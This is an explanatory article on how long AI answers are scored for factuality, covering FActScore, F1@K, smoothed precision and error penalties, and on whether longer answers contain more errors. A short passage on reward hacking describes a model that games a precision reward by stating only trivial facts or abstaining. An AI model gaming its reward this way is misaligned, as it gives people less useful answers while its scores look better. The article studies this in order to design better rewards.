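# Factuality and hallucination in long AI answers: how counting correct and incorrect claims rewards brevity or length

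## What is a hallucination in a long answer, and how are its claims counted?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. An evaluator can check a short answer, such as a date or a name, by comparing it with the correct one. A long answer, such as a biography or an explanation, is harder to check because it can contain dozens of separate claims, some true and some false. Evaluators therefore split the answer into these claims, check each one and combine the results into a score. Some researchers also train models on these scores, and the way the results are combined can then change how much a model writes.

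*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) opens with a ChatGPT biography of the American actress Bridget Moynahan that mixes correct and incorrect claims. It called her an American actress, model and producer, said she was best known for *Grey's Anatomy*, *I, Robot* and *Blue Bloods*, and said she had studied acting at the American Academy of Dramatic Arts. That makes nine separate claims, counting the acting studies and the academy as two. Six are counted as correct, so the passage scores 66.7%. Moynahan did model, and she did appear in *I, Robot* and *Blue Bloods*. The three errors are probably *Grey's Anatomy*, in which she has no recorded role, the academy (her known acting teacher was Iris Klein), and "producer", which has little support beyond a short film she co-produced, released in 2023.

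Given the same request, StableLM, a small open model, described Moynahan as a filmmaker who had created the soap opera *General Hospital* with her husband, Charles Kelly. Its biography scores 10%. A single right-or-wrong mark would give both biographies zero, even though the first contains several true claims about Moynahan and the second almost none. Marking each sentence right or wrong only partly solves this, because ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and about 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported material. Other evaluators had tried a "partly supported" label, but Min and colleagues thought it was too subjective for annotators to agree on.

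Readers are not good at catching such errors unaided. O'Connor's lecture slides, *Factuality* (2025), include a quiz from Min that puts the ChatGPT passage beside three other faulty ones: one in broken English, one about a different Bridget, and one that gives two birthplaces. The quiz marks the fluent ChatGPT passage as the hardest of the four.

### What the word covers

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the everyday sense of a plausible falsehood, but note that the word also commonly means text with no grounding in the model's training data or the user's prompt. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for the second definition in *HalluLens*. They reserve "hallucination" for text that conflicts with the model's input (intrinsic) or its training data (extrinsic), and "factuality" for agreement with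 an outside source.

Bang and colleagues use two examples to distinguish hallucinations from factual errors. In the first, a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is wrong because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so they count it as a factual error and not a hallucination. In the second, a user supplies a document that wrongly places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where they were held according to the document. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but is a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

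The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) sorts the same cases differently, into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input or the instructions. Bang and colleagues object that this scheme conflates factual error with hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition an evaluator picks affects what a benchmark measures. A model that declines to answer when it lacks the information hallucinates less, even though it knows no more than before.

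For long answers, the camps differ less than they seem to. Few evaluators can search a model's whole training data, so Bang and colleagues build their long-answer test from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. Claim counters also check mostly against Wikipedia or the web. They measure factuality in Bang and colleagues' strict sense, even when the published figure is called a "hallucination rate". From here on, "hallucination rate" means the share of an answer's claims that the checker judges wrong or unsupported.

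### From an answer to a score

The unit of counting is the claim, a short statement that contains one piece of information and that a checker can judge on its own. Min and colleagues call it an atomic fact, even when it is false. A claim is supported if the chosen evidence backs it. In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) specifically require at least one passage in the source to support the claim beyond debate. All other claims are unsupported.

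The label "unsupported" therefore covers more than false claims. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a service that combines a language model with a search engine. Thirteen contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were unsupported because a page that should have mentioned the matter did not, as when PerplexityAI said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. Such an omission is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction is. In a separate check, they searched the whole web for evidence of 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people and found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. Some later evaluators use finer labels for this reason. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes unverifiable, non-factual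 and irrelevant claims, though only claims labeled "supported" earn credit.

The counts give two ratios. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by all claims in the answer. Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that actually appear in it. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires deciding what belongs in a good answer, while precision requires only the answer and some evidence. Min and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short biography of Mary I of England, which reports her parentage, her exclusion from the succession and her half-brother's reign. Its precision is high, but it never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

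The counting procedure is now called "decompose-then-verify" and is usually traced to FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They ran it with human annotators as follows.

1. **Choose the questions.** They drew 183 people from Wikidata, a public database, all with Wikipedia pages, and spread them evenly over twenty categories (five levels of fame, four regions of the world). Biographies suited the purpose because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements.
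2. **Collect the answers.** Each model received the request "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. Simple rules detected refusals and set them aside.
3. **Split each answer into claims.** InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022, proposed a list and annotators corrected it. They split a proposed claim further in 18% of cases and merged claims in 34%.
4. **Find evidence and judge.** A different group, freelance fact-checkers, compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
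5. **Add up.** The score of one answer is its factual precision, and the score of a model is the average over its answers.

One sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia shows how the labels work. It listed three television programmes in which she had appeared and gave one programme's full name. Annotators split the sentence into eight claims. They marked four as supported, including her appearance in *ASAP*, and two as unsupported, which were her appearances in the other two programmes. The last two claims said that those other programmes were television shows. Annotators marked these as irrelevant because they only added detail to appearances that Wikipedia did not support.

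Checking the answers was slow and cost Min and colleagues about $4 per answer, with annotators paid $15 to $25 an hour. Two annotators independently judged a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

In symbols, let *y* be an answer, *C* the evidence source and *M* the model:

*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *y* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of all claims in *y*)

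FActScore(*M*) = average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts that *M* answered

Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes there is no dispute about whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet both conditions fairly well, but contested history or politics would not. The formula also assumes that every claim has the same weight. A wrong cause of death lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong film title, and adding ten trivial true statements reduces the effect of one serious error on the score. Equal weighting is more a value judgment than a fact about biographies, and it matters more once developers use the score for training.

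### The 2023 scores and what they leave out

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These were early systems, and scores are "much higher now", according to O'Connor's slides. The figures are still useful because Min and colleagues published the counts behind them.

| Model | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | No answer | FActScore |
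|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

The four columns from "Supported" to "No answer" divide up all the prompts, including those the model refused. ChatGPT's supported share on that basis is 50.0%. Dividing by the 85.8% of prompts that it answered gives the published score of 58.3%. If refusals counted as zero, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink from about 16 points to about 8. Neither treatment is obviously right, because a refusal gives the reader no false information but no useful information either. The published score alone doesn't show that ChatGPT left about one in seven prompts unanswered.

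By the same arithmetic, irrelevant claims stay in the denominator and lower a model's score. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score to roughly 85% and ChatGPT's to roughly 65%. PerplexityAI would gain the most, more than ten points, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

Average precision also depends on which people are chosen. ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure, and an average over evenly filled categories probably includes a larger share of obscure people than ordinary users ask about. Precision also fell towards the end of an answer.

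Min and colleagues acknowledged that the score's main omission is recall, since it measures only precision. They warned that a model may score higher if it abstains too often or "generates text with fewer facts", even when nobody wants that behaviour. In the Moynahan biography, deleting the three failed claims raises the score from 66.7% to 100%, which is a real improvement. Deleting four of the true claims as well leaves only two claims, but the score is still 100%.

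Real models differed in this way. When Min and colleagues extended the comparison to 500 more people, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per answer and ChatGPT about 37. Among small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both had precision near 40%. Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography, of which about 7 would have been supported, while Vicuna made about 46, of which about 18 would have been supported. Vicuna's detail level, the number of supported claims in an answer, was more than twice Alpaca's, but so was its number of unsupported claims, about 27 against 10. Because the two models have nearly the same precision, it cannot show which biography serves a reader better. Min and colleagues recommended publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

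Having people check the 6,500 biographies in that larger comparison would have cost about $26,000, at $4 each, so Min and colleagues automated the procedure. InstructGPT split the answers into claims, a search component fetched Wikipedia passages, and a second language model judged each claim true or false. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, though which version was best depended on the model being tested.

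Automation opened the method to other subjects. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes the main successors. SAFE runs a web search for each claim, and VeriScore extracts only the claims that a checker could verify. VeriFastScore and FaStFact run faster. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE extended the method beyond biographies and added a relevance check, and VeriScore's designers then objected that this check discarded claims worth verifying.

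All of them depend on splitting the answer into claims well. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a claim should be the size the checker expects, follow from the original sentence, and make sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns. Current models can do this well, at least on easy material. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 machine-split claims by hand and found one that misreported the answer and three omissions. Splitting and checking go wrong in other settings.

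### Rewards and preference pairs

Once a computer can produce the score, developers can use it to train a language model. The model first learns the patterns of language from a large body of text, which is called pretraining. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour. Reinforcement learning is one way to do this. The model writes an answer, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. This cycle repeats many times and does not require anyone to write example answers for the model to copy.

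In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is a number given to each answer. It usually comes from a second model that developers have fitted to people's judgements of answers. It can also come from a formula, and O'Connor's slides list factuality scores as one possible source. If the reward were factual precision, ChatGPT's biography of Moynahan would get 0.667 and StableLM's would get 0.10. An answer with three claims, all supported, would get 1, and so would an answer with thirty supported claims. The training algorithm receives only the number, so it would not favour the more informative answer. Developers have to build whatever they care about into the reward, or some other part of the training, for it to have an effect.

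A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or an automatic scorer has marked as better. For example, a developer can sample several biographies of the same person, score them automatically, and pair a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. RLHF uses such pairs to fit a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that step and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The pairs don't record why an answer was preferred, so if the preferred biographies are also consistently shorter, the model can learn brevity along with accuracy, or instead of it.

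Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that the designers did not want. The model doesn't have to intend this, since the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. Bang and colleagues warn of the same problem in benchmarks, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. A model rewarded for precision could raise its score by getting more of its claims right, which is hard, or by writing only that Bridget Moynahan is an American actress.

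## Which scoring rules favour short answers, and which favour long ones?

Alpaca's and Vicuna's biographies have nearly the same precision, with about 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims in each of Alpaca's and about 18 and 27 in each of Vicuna's. If an evaluator only counts supported claims, Vicuna wins. If the evaluator also subtracts a point for every unsupported claim, Alpaca wins with −3 against −9, although an empty answer would beat both with 0. Alpaca wins whenever the penalty for an unsupported claim is more than about 0.65 points.

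Every scoring rule weighs unsupported claims against supported ones, either openly or through the way it combines the counts. Suppose that a model has written part of an answer and could add one more claim. Let *S* be the number of supported claims so far, *N* the number of unsupported claims and *T* = *S* + *N* the total. Let *p* be the probability that the checker will label the next claim supported. Under each rule, adding the claim raises the expected score only if *p* exceeds a threshold. The higher the threshold, the more the rule favours short answers over long ones. The thresholds below are original derivations from the published formulas unless the text names a paper, and the worked example is hypothetical.

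### Ten claims to choose from

Suppose a model can make ten claims about a person and can accurately estimate how likely each one is to pass the check. The probabilities are .98, .95, .90, .85, .80, .60, .45, .30, .20 and .10. The first claims might give the person's profession and nationality, and the last ones a minor award or the name of a school. The model states the claims in this order and can stop at any point. If it stops after five, the expected number of supported claims is .98 + .95 + .90 + .85 + .80 = 4.48, and the expected number of unsupported claims is 0.52.

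The table shows each rule's score at every possible length, with the best value in each column in bold. The *S* column is also the score under a plain count. F1@3, F1@8 and F1@20 are versions of F1@K, which combines precision with a target number of supported claims, *K*.

| Claims stated (*T*) | *p* of the last one | Expected *S* | Precision | *S* − *N* | *S* − 3*N* | F1@3 | F1@8 | F1@20 | *S*/(*T* + 1) |
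|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .98 | 0.98 | **.980** | 0.96 | 0.92 | .490 | .218 | .093 | .490 |
| 2 | .95 | 1.93 | .965 | 1.86 | 1.72 | .772 | .386 | .175 | .643 |
| 3 | .90 | 2.83 | .943 | 2.66 | 2.32 | .943 | .515 | .246 | .708 |
| 4 | .85 | 3.68 | .920 | 3.36 | 2.72 | **.958** | .613 | .307 | .736 |
| 5 | .80 | 4.48 | .896 | 3.96 | **2.92** | .945 | .689 | .358 | **.747** |
| 6 | .60 | 5.08 | .847 | **4.16** | 2.32 | .917 | .726 | .391 | .726 |
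| 7 | .45 | 5.53 | .790 | 4.06 | 1.12 | .883 | **.737** | .410 | .691 |
| 8 | .30 | 5.83 | .729 | 3.66 | −0.68 | .843 | .729 | **.4164** | .648 |
| 9 | .20 | 6.03 | .670 | 3.06 | −2.88 | .802 | .709 | .4159 | .603 |
| 10 | .10 | **6.13** | .613 | 2.26 | −5.48 | .760 | .681 | .409 | .557 |

These figures come from putting the expected counts into the formulas. This approximation doesn't affect most columns, because those scores rise linearly with *S* for a given length. It does affect F1@K when an answer can contain more than *K* supported claims. For F1@3 with four claims, averaging over every combination of right and wrong claims, treated as independent, gives .950 instead of .958, but four is still the best length.

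### Precision and the plain count

Adding a claim changes the expected precision from *S*/*T* to (*S* + *p*)/(*T* + 1). The new value is higher exactly when

*p* > *S*/*T*

so the next claim must be more likely to pass than the average claim already in the answer. In the example, the second claim has a 95% chance of being right and still lowers the score, because the first had a 98% chance. The best answer is one claim long. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, note that a model can produce a single correct fact far more easily than fifty without a mistake.

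Precision can also favour adding claims. If 60% of an answer's claims are correct, adding one with an 80% chance of being correct will, on average, raise its precision. A model can therefore raise its precision by adding very safe claims as well as by deleting doubtful ones.

Precision is also undefined for an answer with no claims, because it would require dividing zero by zero. Evaluators have to choose how to score such answers, and the choice can greatly affect the result. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested a model trained with FAITH, a method whose reward was built for short questions. On a set of factual instructions, the model's answers contained an average of 0.1 checkable claims. Its precision was .101 when answers without claims were scored as zero, and .781 when they were left out. Min and colleagues follow the second convention when they set refusals aside.

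A plain count of supported claims favours long answers. A claim with probability *p* of being supported adds *p* to the expected count, so including any claim with a chance above zero raises the expected score. In the example, the best answer therefore uses all ten claims. The tenth has only a 10% chance of being right, but including it still raises the expected count from 6.03 to 6.13.

### A fixed price for each error

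The most direct way to balance the two is to subtract a penalty, λ, for every unsupported claim:

score = *S* − λ*N*

A further claim earns 1 with probability *p* and costs λ with probability 1 − *p*. The expected change is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is positive when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% with λ = 1, 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. A designer who wants only claims with a probability above *t* should set λ to *t*/(1 − *t*). In the example, the best length is six claims with λ = 1 and five with λ = 3. The extra claim has a 60% chance of being right, so including it raises the expected score when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct claim, but lowers it when the penalty is three times the reward.

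This threshold stays the same whatever else is in the answer. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, draw the same distinction for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. If each kind of mistake carries a fixed penalty, the best threshold depends only on those penalties, but if the goal is a high F1 score, it also depends on how well the classifier does on all the other items.

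Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use a fixed cut-off to decide what to include in an answer. They split a model's reasoning into steps, check the claims in each step, and label the step reliable if the share of supported claims reaches the cut-off. The final answer should then rely only on reliable steps. They argue that such a cut-off is approximately optimal when the gains and losses from including material are unequal, which is also the reasoning behind λ, but their cut-off applies to whole steps. If it were 75%, a step with three supported claims and one unsupported claim would pass, and the unsupported claim could end up in the answer.

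Luo and colleagues tried this on 1,000 answers, using OpenAI's GPT-5 to rewrite them. The average factuality score rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. That increase alone doesn't show whether the filter was worthwhile for a particular λ, because removing unreliable steps also removes some supported claims. With λ = 1, deleting two errors and three supported claims lowers the score, even if precision rises.

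Under the fixed penalty, an empty answer scores zero and an answer made of doubtful claims scores less than zero, so a model with no claims above the threshold does best by stating nothing. Under the plain count or F1@K, an empty answer also scores zero, but no answer can score lower, so any claim with some chance of being right is better than none.

Evaluators have to choose the value of λ themselves, and a single λ still weights every error equally, as FActScore does. The score *S* − λ*N* also has no upper limit, so when it is averaged over many questions, a famous person about whom the model can state forty correct facts can affect the average far more than an obscure person about whom it can state three.

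### F1@K and its target number

None of the rules so far says how much a complete answer should contain. Factual recall would, but it needs a list of expected facts, which F1@K replaces with a number. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, took the measure from SAFE, the web-search method, and describe *K* as the minimum number of factual claims that an answer needs for perfect recall. The definition has three parts:

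*P* = *S*/*T*

*R*<sub>*K*</sub> = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@K = 2 × *P* × *R*<sub>*K*</sub> ÷ (*P* + *R*<sub>*K*</sub>), or 0 if *S* = 0

The last line is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers. With a precision of .9 and a recall of .1, the ordinary average is .5 and the harmonic mean is .18. High precision therefore cannot make up for a nearly empty answer. For example, the FAITH model's biographies contained an average of 0.6 claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* measured their precision at .372 after removing irrelevant claims, against .283 for the untrained model. But with *K* = 20, their F1@K was .036, against .325 for the untrained model.

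*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that an answer gets a high F1@K only if it is both highly factual and sufficiently detailed. The choice of *K* determines how much detail is sufficient. In the ten-claim example, an answer with four claims scores .958 when *K* is 3 and .307 when *K* is 20.

The reason is easier to see once the formula is simplified. While an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, recall is *S*/*K*, and the harmonic mean of *S*/*T* and *S*/*K* becomes

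F1@K = 2*S*/(*K* + *T*)

Adding a claim changes this to 2(*S* + *p*)/(*K* + *T* + 1), which is higher when

*p* > *S*/(*K* + *T*)

The right-hand side is half the current score. If an answer's F1@K is .70, adding any claim with more than a 35% chance of being right will raise it on average. Since the score cannot exceed 1, the threshold in this range never rises above 50%.

Lipton and colleagues proved the corresponding result for classifiers in 2014. The F1 score for classifiers has the same form, with the actual number of correct items in place of *K*. If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that items it rates at 70% are correct 70% of the time, the best cut-off is half the best achievable F1. Unlike a classifier, which cannot find more correct items than there are, an answer can contain more than *K* supported claims, because *K* is only a target. The incentive changes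 when an answer does so.

Once an answer has *K* supported claims, its recall stays at 1 and its score is 2*P*/(*P* + 1), which depends only on precision. To raise the score, a new claim's chance of being right must then exceed the current precision, whereas before it only had to exceed half the score. In the example with *K* = 3, this change happens around the fourth claim. The fifth has an 80% chance of being right, which would easily have met the earlier condition but is below the current precision of 92%, so adding it lowers the score. Without the limit on recall, the same formula would have favoured six claims instead of four.

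With *K* = 8, the best length is seven claims. The seventh raises the score because its 45% chance of being right is more than half the score at that point, which is about 36%. With *K* = 20, the best length is eight, because the ninth claim has a 20% chance of being right, just below the required 20.8%. The candidate claims and their probabilities were the same each time, so changing *K* alone moved the best length from four to seven to eight.

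*K* therefore effectively sets a target length for the answer. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes it in similar terms, as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. In one of the paper's tasks, the user supplies a list of claims and wants all of them in the text, so *K* is the length of the list. Open questions come with no such list, so evaluators often set *K* to the median number of claims in a collection of model answers, a choice that some have criticised.

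When *K* is the median number of claims per answer, it usually includes unsupported claims, while recall gives credit only for supported ones. An answer of ordinary length with ordinary mistakes will therefore fall short of *K*, and adding claims can raise its score even when they are more likely wrong than right.

*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had checked by hand. The biographies averaged 31 claims, of which 20 were supported, and *K* was 32. For a biography with those counts, a new claim raises F1@K if it has more than about a 32% chance of being supported (20 ÷ (31 + 32)), but it needs more than about 65% (20 ÷ 31) to raise precision. A claim with a 40% chance would raise F1@K and lower precision.

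F1@K adds to what precision shows mainly when some answers are much shorter or longer than the target of *K* claims. If an answer contains exactly *K* claims, the formula becomes 2*S*/(2*T*), which is the same as precision. In the same data, Marinescu and colleagues' biographies were close to that length on average, and their precision and F1@K scores are almost identical. One version of their automatic checker gave a precision of .60 and an F1@K of .59, and another gave .42 for both.

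### How cheap an error becomes under F1@K

The threshold under F1@K can be turned into a penalty and compared with λ. If the current score is *F*, the threshold is *F*/2, and a fixed penalty with the same threshold would be

λ = *F*/(2 − *F*)

This gives a penalty of about 0.58 at the best length for *K* = 8, where *F* is .737, and about 0.26 for *K* = 20. At 0.26, an unsupported claim lowers the score by roughly a quarter of the amount that a supported one raises it. Below *K*, the penalty never exceeds 1, so this is the wrong rule, or at least the wrong *K*, for a developer who thinks that a false claim does more harm than a true claim does good.

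The penalty is also lowest for answers that already score badly. Luo and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an average F1@K of about 40% on biographies and about 75% on FactBench, a benchmark built from real users' prompts. For answers still short of *K*, a further claim would need on average about a 20% chance of being right to raise the score in a biography, and about 38% on FactBench. The rule would therefore reward more doubtful claims in biographies, where the model was less reliable.

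Lipton and colleagues give a simple example of this effect. An item with a 10% chance of being correct belongs in the selection with the best F1 if it is the most likely item available. But if the same item is in a large group where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the item would need a probability above 1/3 to be included. Whether to include an item therefore depends on the other items. In long answers, a doubtful claim may raise the score when the answer is about an obscure person, but a claim with the same chance of being correct may lower it when the person is famous.

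They also consider a classifier that cannot tell correct items from incorrect ones and gives them all the same probability. Its best strategy under F1 is to accept everything. F1@K similarly rewards adding claims until the answer has *K* supported ones. Suppose every claim a model could make has a 40% chance of being right, and *K* is 20. An answer with 20 claims would have 8 supported ones and score .40. An answer with 50 claims would have 20 supported and 30 unsupported, and score about .57. Precision is 40% in both cases. Under a fixed penalty with λ = 1, the model would score best by writing nothing.

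Scoring rules that change the weight on recall still have to set a target. A common variant, Fβ, gives more weight to recall when β is above 1. For answers with fewer supported claims than the target, the score is (1 + β²)*S*/(β²*K* + *T*), so β affects the ranking only by multiplying *K* by β². For answers with fewer than five supported claims, setting β to 2 and *K* to 5 produces the same ranking as ordinary F1 with *K* = 20.

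Applying these formulas to published averages can give the wrong score, because evaluators usually score each answer separately and then average the scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the untrained model's biographies averaged 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, with *K* = 20. Putting those averages into the formula gives about .50, but the published score is .370. Part of the gap arises because a very detailed biography of a famous person can contain more than *K* supported claims, and the extra claims raise the average count without raising recall.

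### Smoothed precision and a bonus for detail

Chen and colleagues divide by one more than the number of claims, which they call smoothed precision:

score = *S*/(*T* + 1)

They added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also changes the best length. The expected score after another claim is (*S* + *p*)/(*T* + 2), which is an improvement when

*p* > *S*/(*T* + 1)

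so the next claim has to beat the current score, which is always a little lower than precision. The effect is the same as starting every answer with one unsupported claim already counted against it. A single claim with a 98% chance of being right now scores .49 instead of .98, and the model has a reason to continue. In the example, the best length rises from one claim to five.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that this term rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same. At a precision of 80%, an answer with one claim would have an expected score of .40, one with ten claims would score .73 and one with fifty would score .78. Smoothing therefore penalises very short answers, but adding claims to an answer that already has a few dozen raises its score very little.

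Smoothed precision and F1@K both depend on *S*/(*T* + *c*), where *c* is a number added to the length of the answer. Setting *c* to 0 gives ordinary precision, 1 gives smoothed precision, and *K* gives half of F1@K while the answer has fewer than *K* supported claims. A designer can favour longer answers by raising *c*. As *c* gets very large, the length of the answer hardly affects the denominator, so the ranking approaches a plain count of supported claims.

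Chen and colleagues' full reward adds two more terms:

reward = *S*/(*T* + 1) + *w* × log(1 + *S*) + *m* × *J*

The second term, weighted by *w*, rewards detail. The paper's symbol for this weight is λ, but it is unrelated to the error penalty above. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. With natural logarithms, going from one supported claim to two adds about 0.41 before weighting, and going from thirty to thirty-one adds about 0.03. In the third term, *J* is 1 if a language model judges the whole answer better than a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and *m* is its weight. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content.

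On its own, the detail term would reward adding any claim with a chance above zero of being correct, as a plain count does. Chen and colleagues tried two nonzero weights for it, 0.01 and 0.1. Adding the term to smoothed precision at either weight lowers the threshold only slightly, and the best length in the ten-claim example remains five, leaving aside the judge's term. The weight would have to be just above 0.2 before the sixth claim, which has a 60% chance of being correct, was worth including. The judge's term has no threshold for a single claim because it is based on comparing whole answers.

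### Counting answers that contain any error

An evaluator can also count answers instead of claims and record only whether each answer contains at least one error. If every claim has the same chance of error, *e*, and the errors are independent, the share of answers with an error is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*T*</sup>

At an error rate of 2% per claim, 18% of answers with 10 claims would contain at least one error, compared with 64% of answers with 50. Both have an expected precision of 98%. Under *S* − *N*, the longer answer scores 48 and the shorter one 9.6, but counting the answers that contain an error would make the longer ones look more than three times worse. To bring the figure for 50 claims down to 18%, the model would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.4% per claim.

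This measure would be a stricter reward than precision. An answer with no errors would earn 1 and any other answer 0, so every claim that isn't certain to be correct would lower the expected reward. The first five claims in the example have an average precision of about 90%, but the chance that all five are right is 57%. Adding the sixth lowers that chance to 34%. An empty answer contains no errors, so it would earn 1 unless the designer made an exception for it.

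The 64% figure depends on errors being independent, but in practice they often occur together. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the employer, the birthplace and the dates wrong at once. If claims came in groups of five that were all right or all wrong, a 50-claim answer with a 2% error rate would have an 18% risk of at least one error, the same as ten independent claims. The figure also depends on the fiftieth claim being as reliable as the first. If reliability drops as an answer gets longer, the risk for long answers is higher than the formula gives.

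## Do longer answers contain a larger share of errors?

Longer answers contain a larger share of errors in most experiments, but length alone seems to raise that share by only a few percentage points. The subject of the answer can matter much more. Min and colleagues found both effects in biographies written by three systems, all of which had lower precision towards the end of an answer and on more obscure people. PerplexityAI's precision fell by half, in relative terms, as the subjects became rarer, even though it could look them up with a search engine.

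Min and colleagues suggested two causes for the position effect. A biography usually opens with the person's nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and then moves on to rarer details. Early errors may also lead to later ones, for example when a model names the wrong university and then invents a degree to go with it. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites three earlier papers for the second explanation. A third possibility is that a model becomes less reliable as the text it has to take into account gets longer.

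These explanations call for different remedies. If the first errors cause the later ones, correcting them early would help. If the length of the text itself causes errors, writing the answer in separate pieces would help. If the model has run out of facts it can reliably produce, it has to stop earlier or look things up.

Comparing the long and short answers that a model happens to write can't show whether length itself raises the share of errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do. But uncertainty may lead a model both to write more and to make more errors. A better test keeps the question the same and changes only the requested length.

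### Testing the explanations against each other

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked the model for biographies of the 183 people Min and colleagues had used and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Their checker compared each claim with a Wikipedia page and ran a Google search if the page did not support the claim. On a sample of 786 claims, the checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time.

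In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9% between 100 and 500 words. Part of this decline could be checker error, since evidence for true but obscure details is harder to find. The Google search reduces that problem but probably doesn't remove it.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of the added text's precision. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and a longer biography keeps what the shorter one said, the 400 words added to a 100-word biography would have a precision of about 89.5%. The 500-word version would contain nearly five times as many supported claims and between eight and nine times as many unsupported ones. It would have lower precision than the short version but would score higher under a fixed penalty of three points per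 error, because the precision of the added claims is well above the 75% threshold. With a penalty of nine points, the short version would score higher, because the added claims fall just below the 90% threshold.

By the same arithmetic, precision is about 90% in both the second hundred words and the three hundred after that, so most of the drop comes soon after the opening. Another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments shows the same pattern. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence of a biography, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all the sentences after the first.

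**Early errors.** Zhao and colleagues first looked at whether errors occur close together. They wrote each biography as a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for an unsupported claim, and calculated how strongly each value was related to the value *k* places later:

*r*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *x̄*)(*x*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> − *x̄*) ÷ Σ(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *x̄*)²

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the value at position *t* and *x̄* is the average for that biography. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances. Zhao and colleagues call the effect weak. Still, if 10% of claims are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim directly after an error has about a 19% chance of being wrong. The effect fades too quickly to explain a decline over hundreds of words.

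The formula also can't detect an early mistake that makes the whole answer worse, such as describing the wrong person, because it compares each claim with the average for its own biography.

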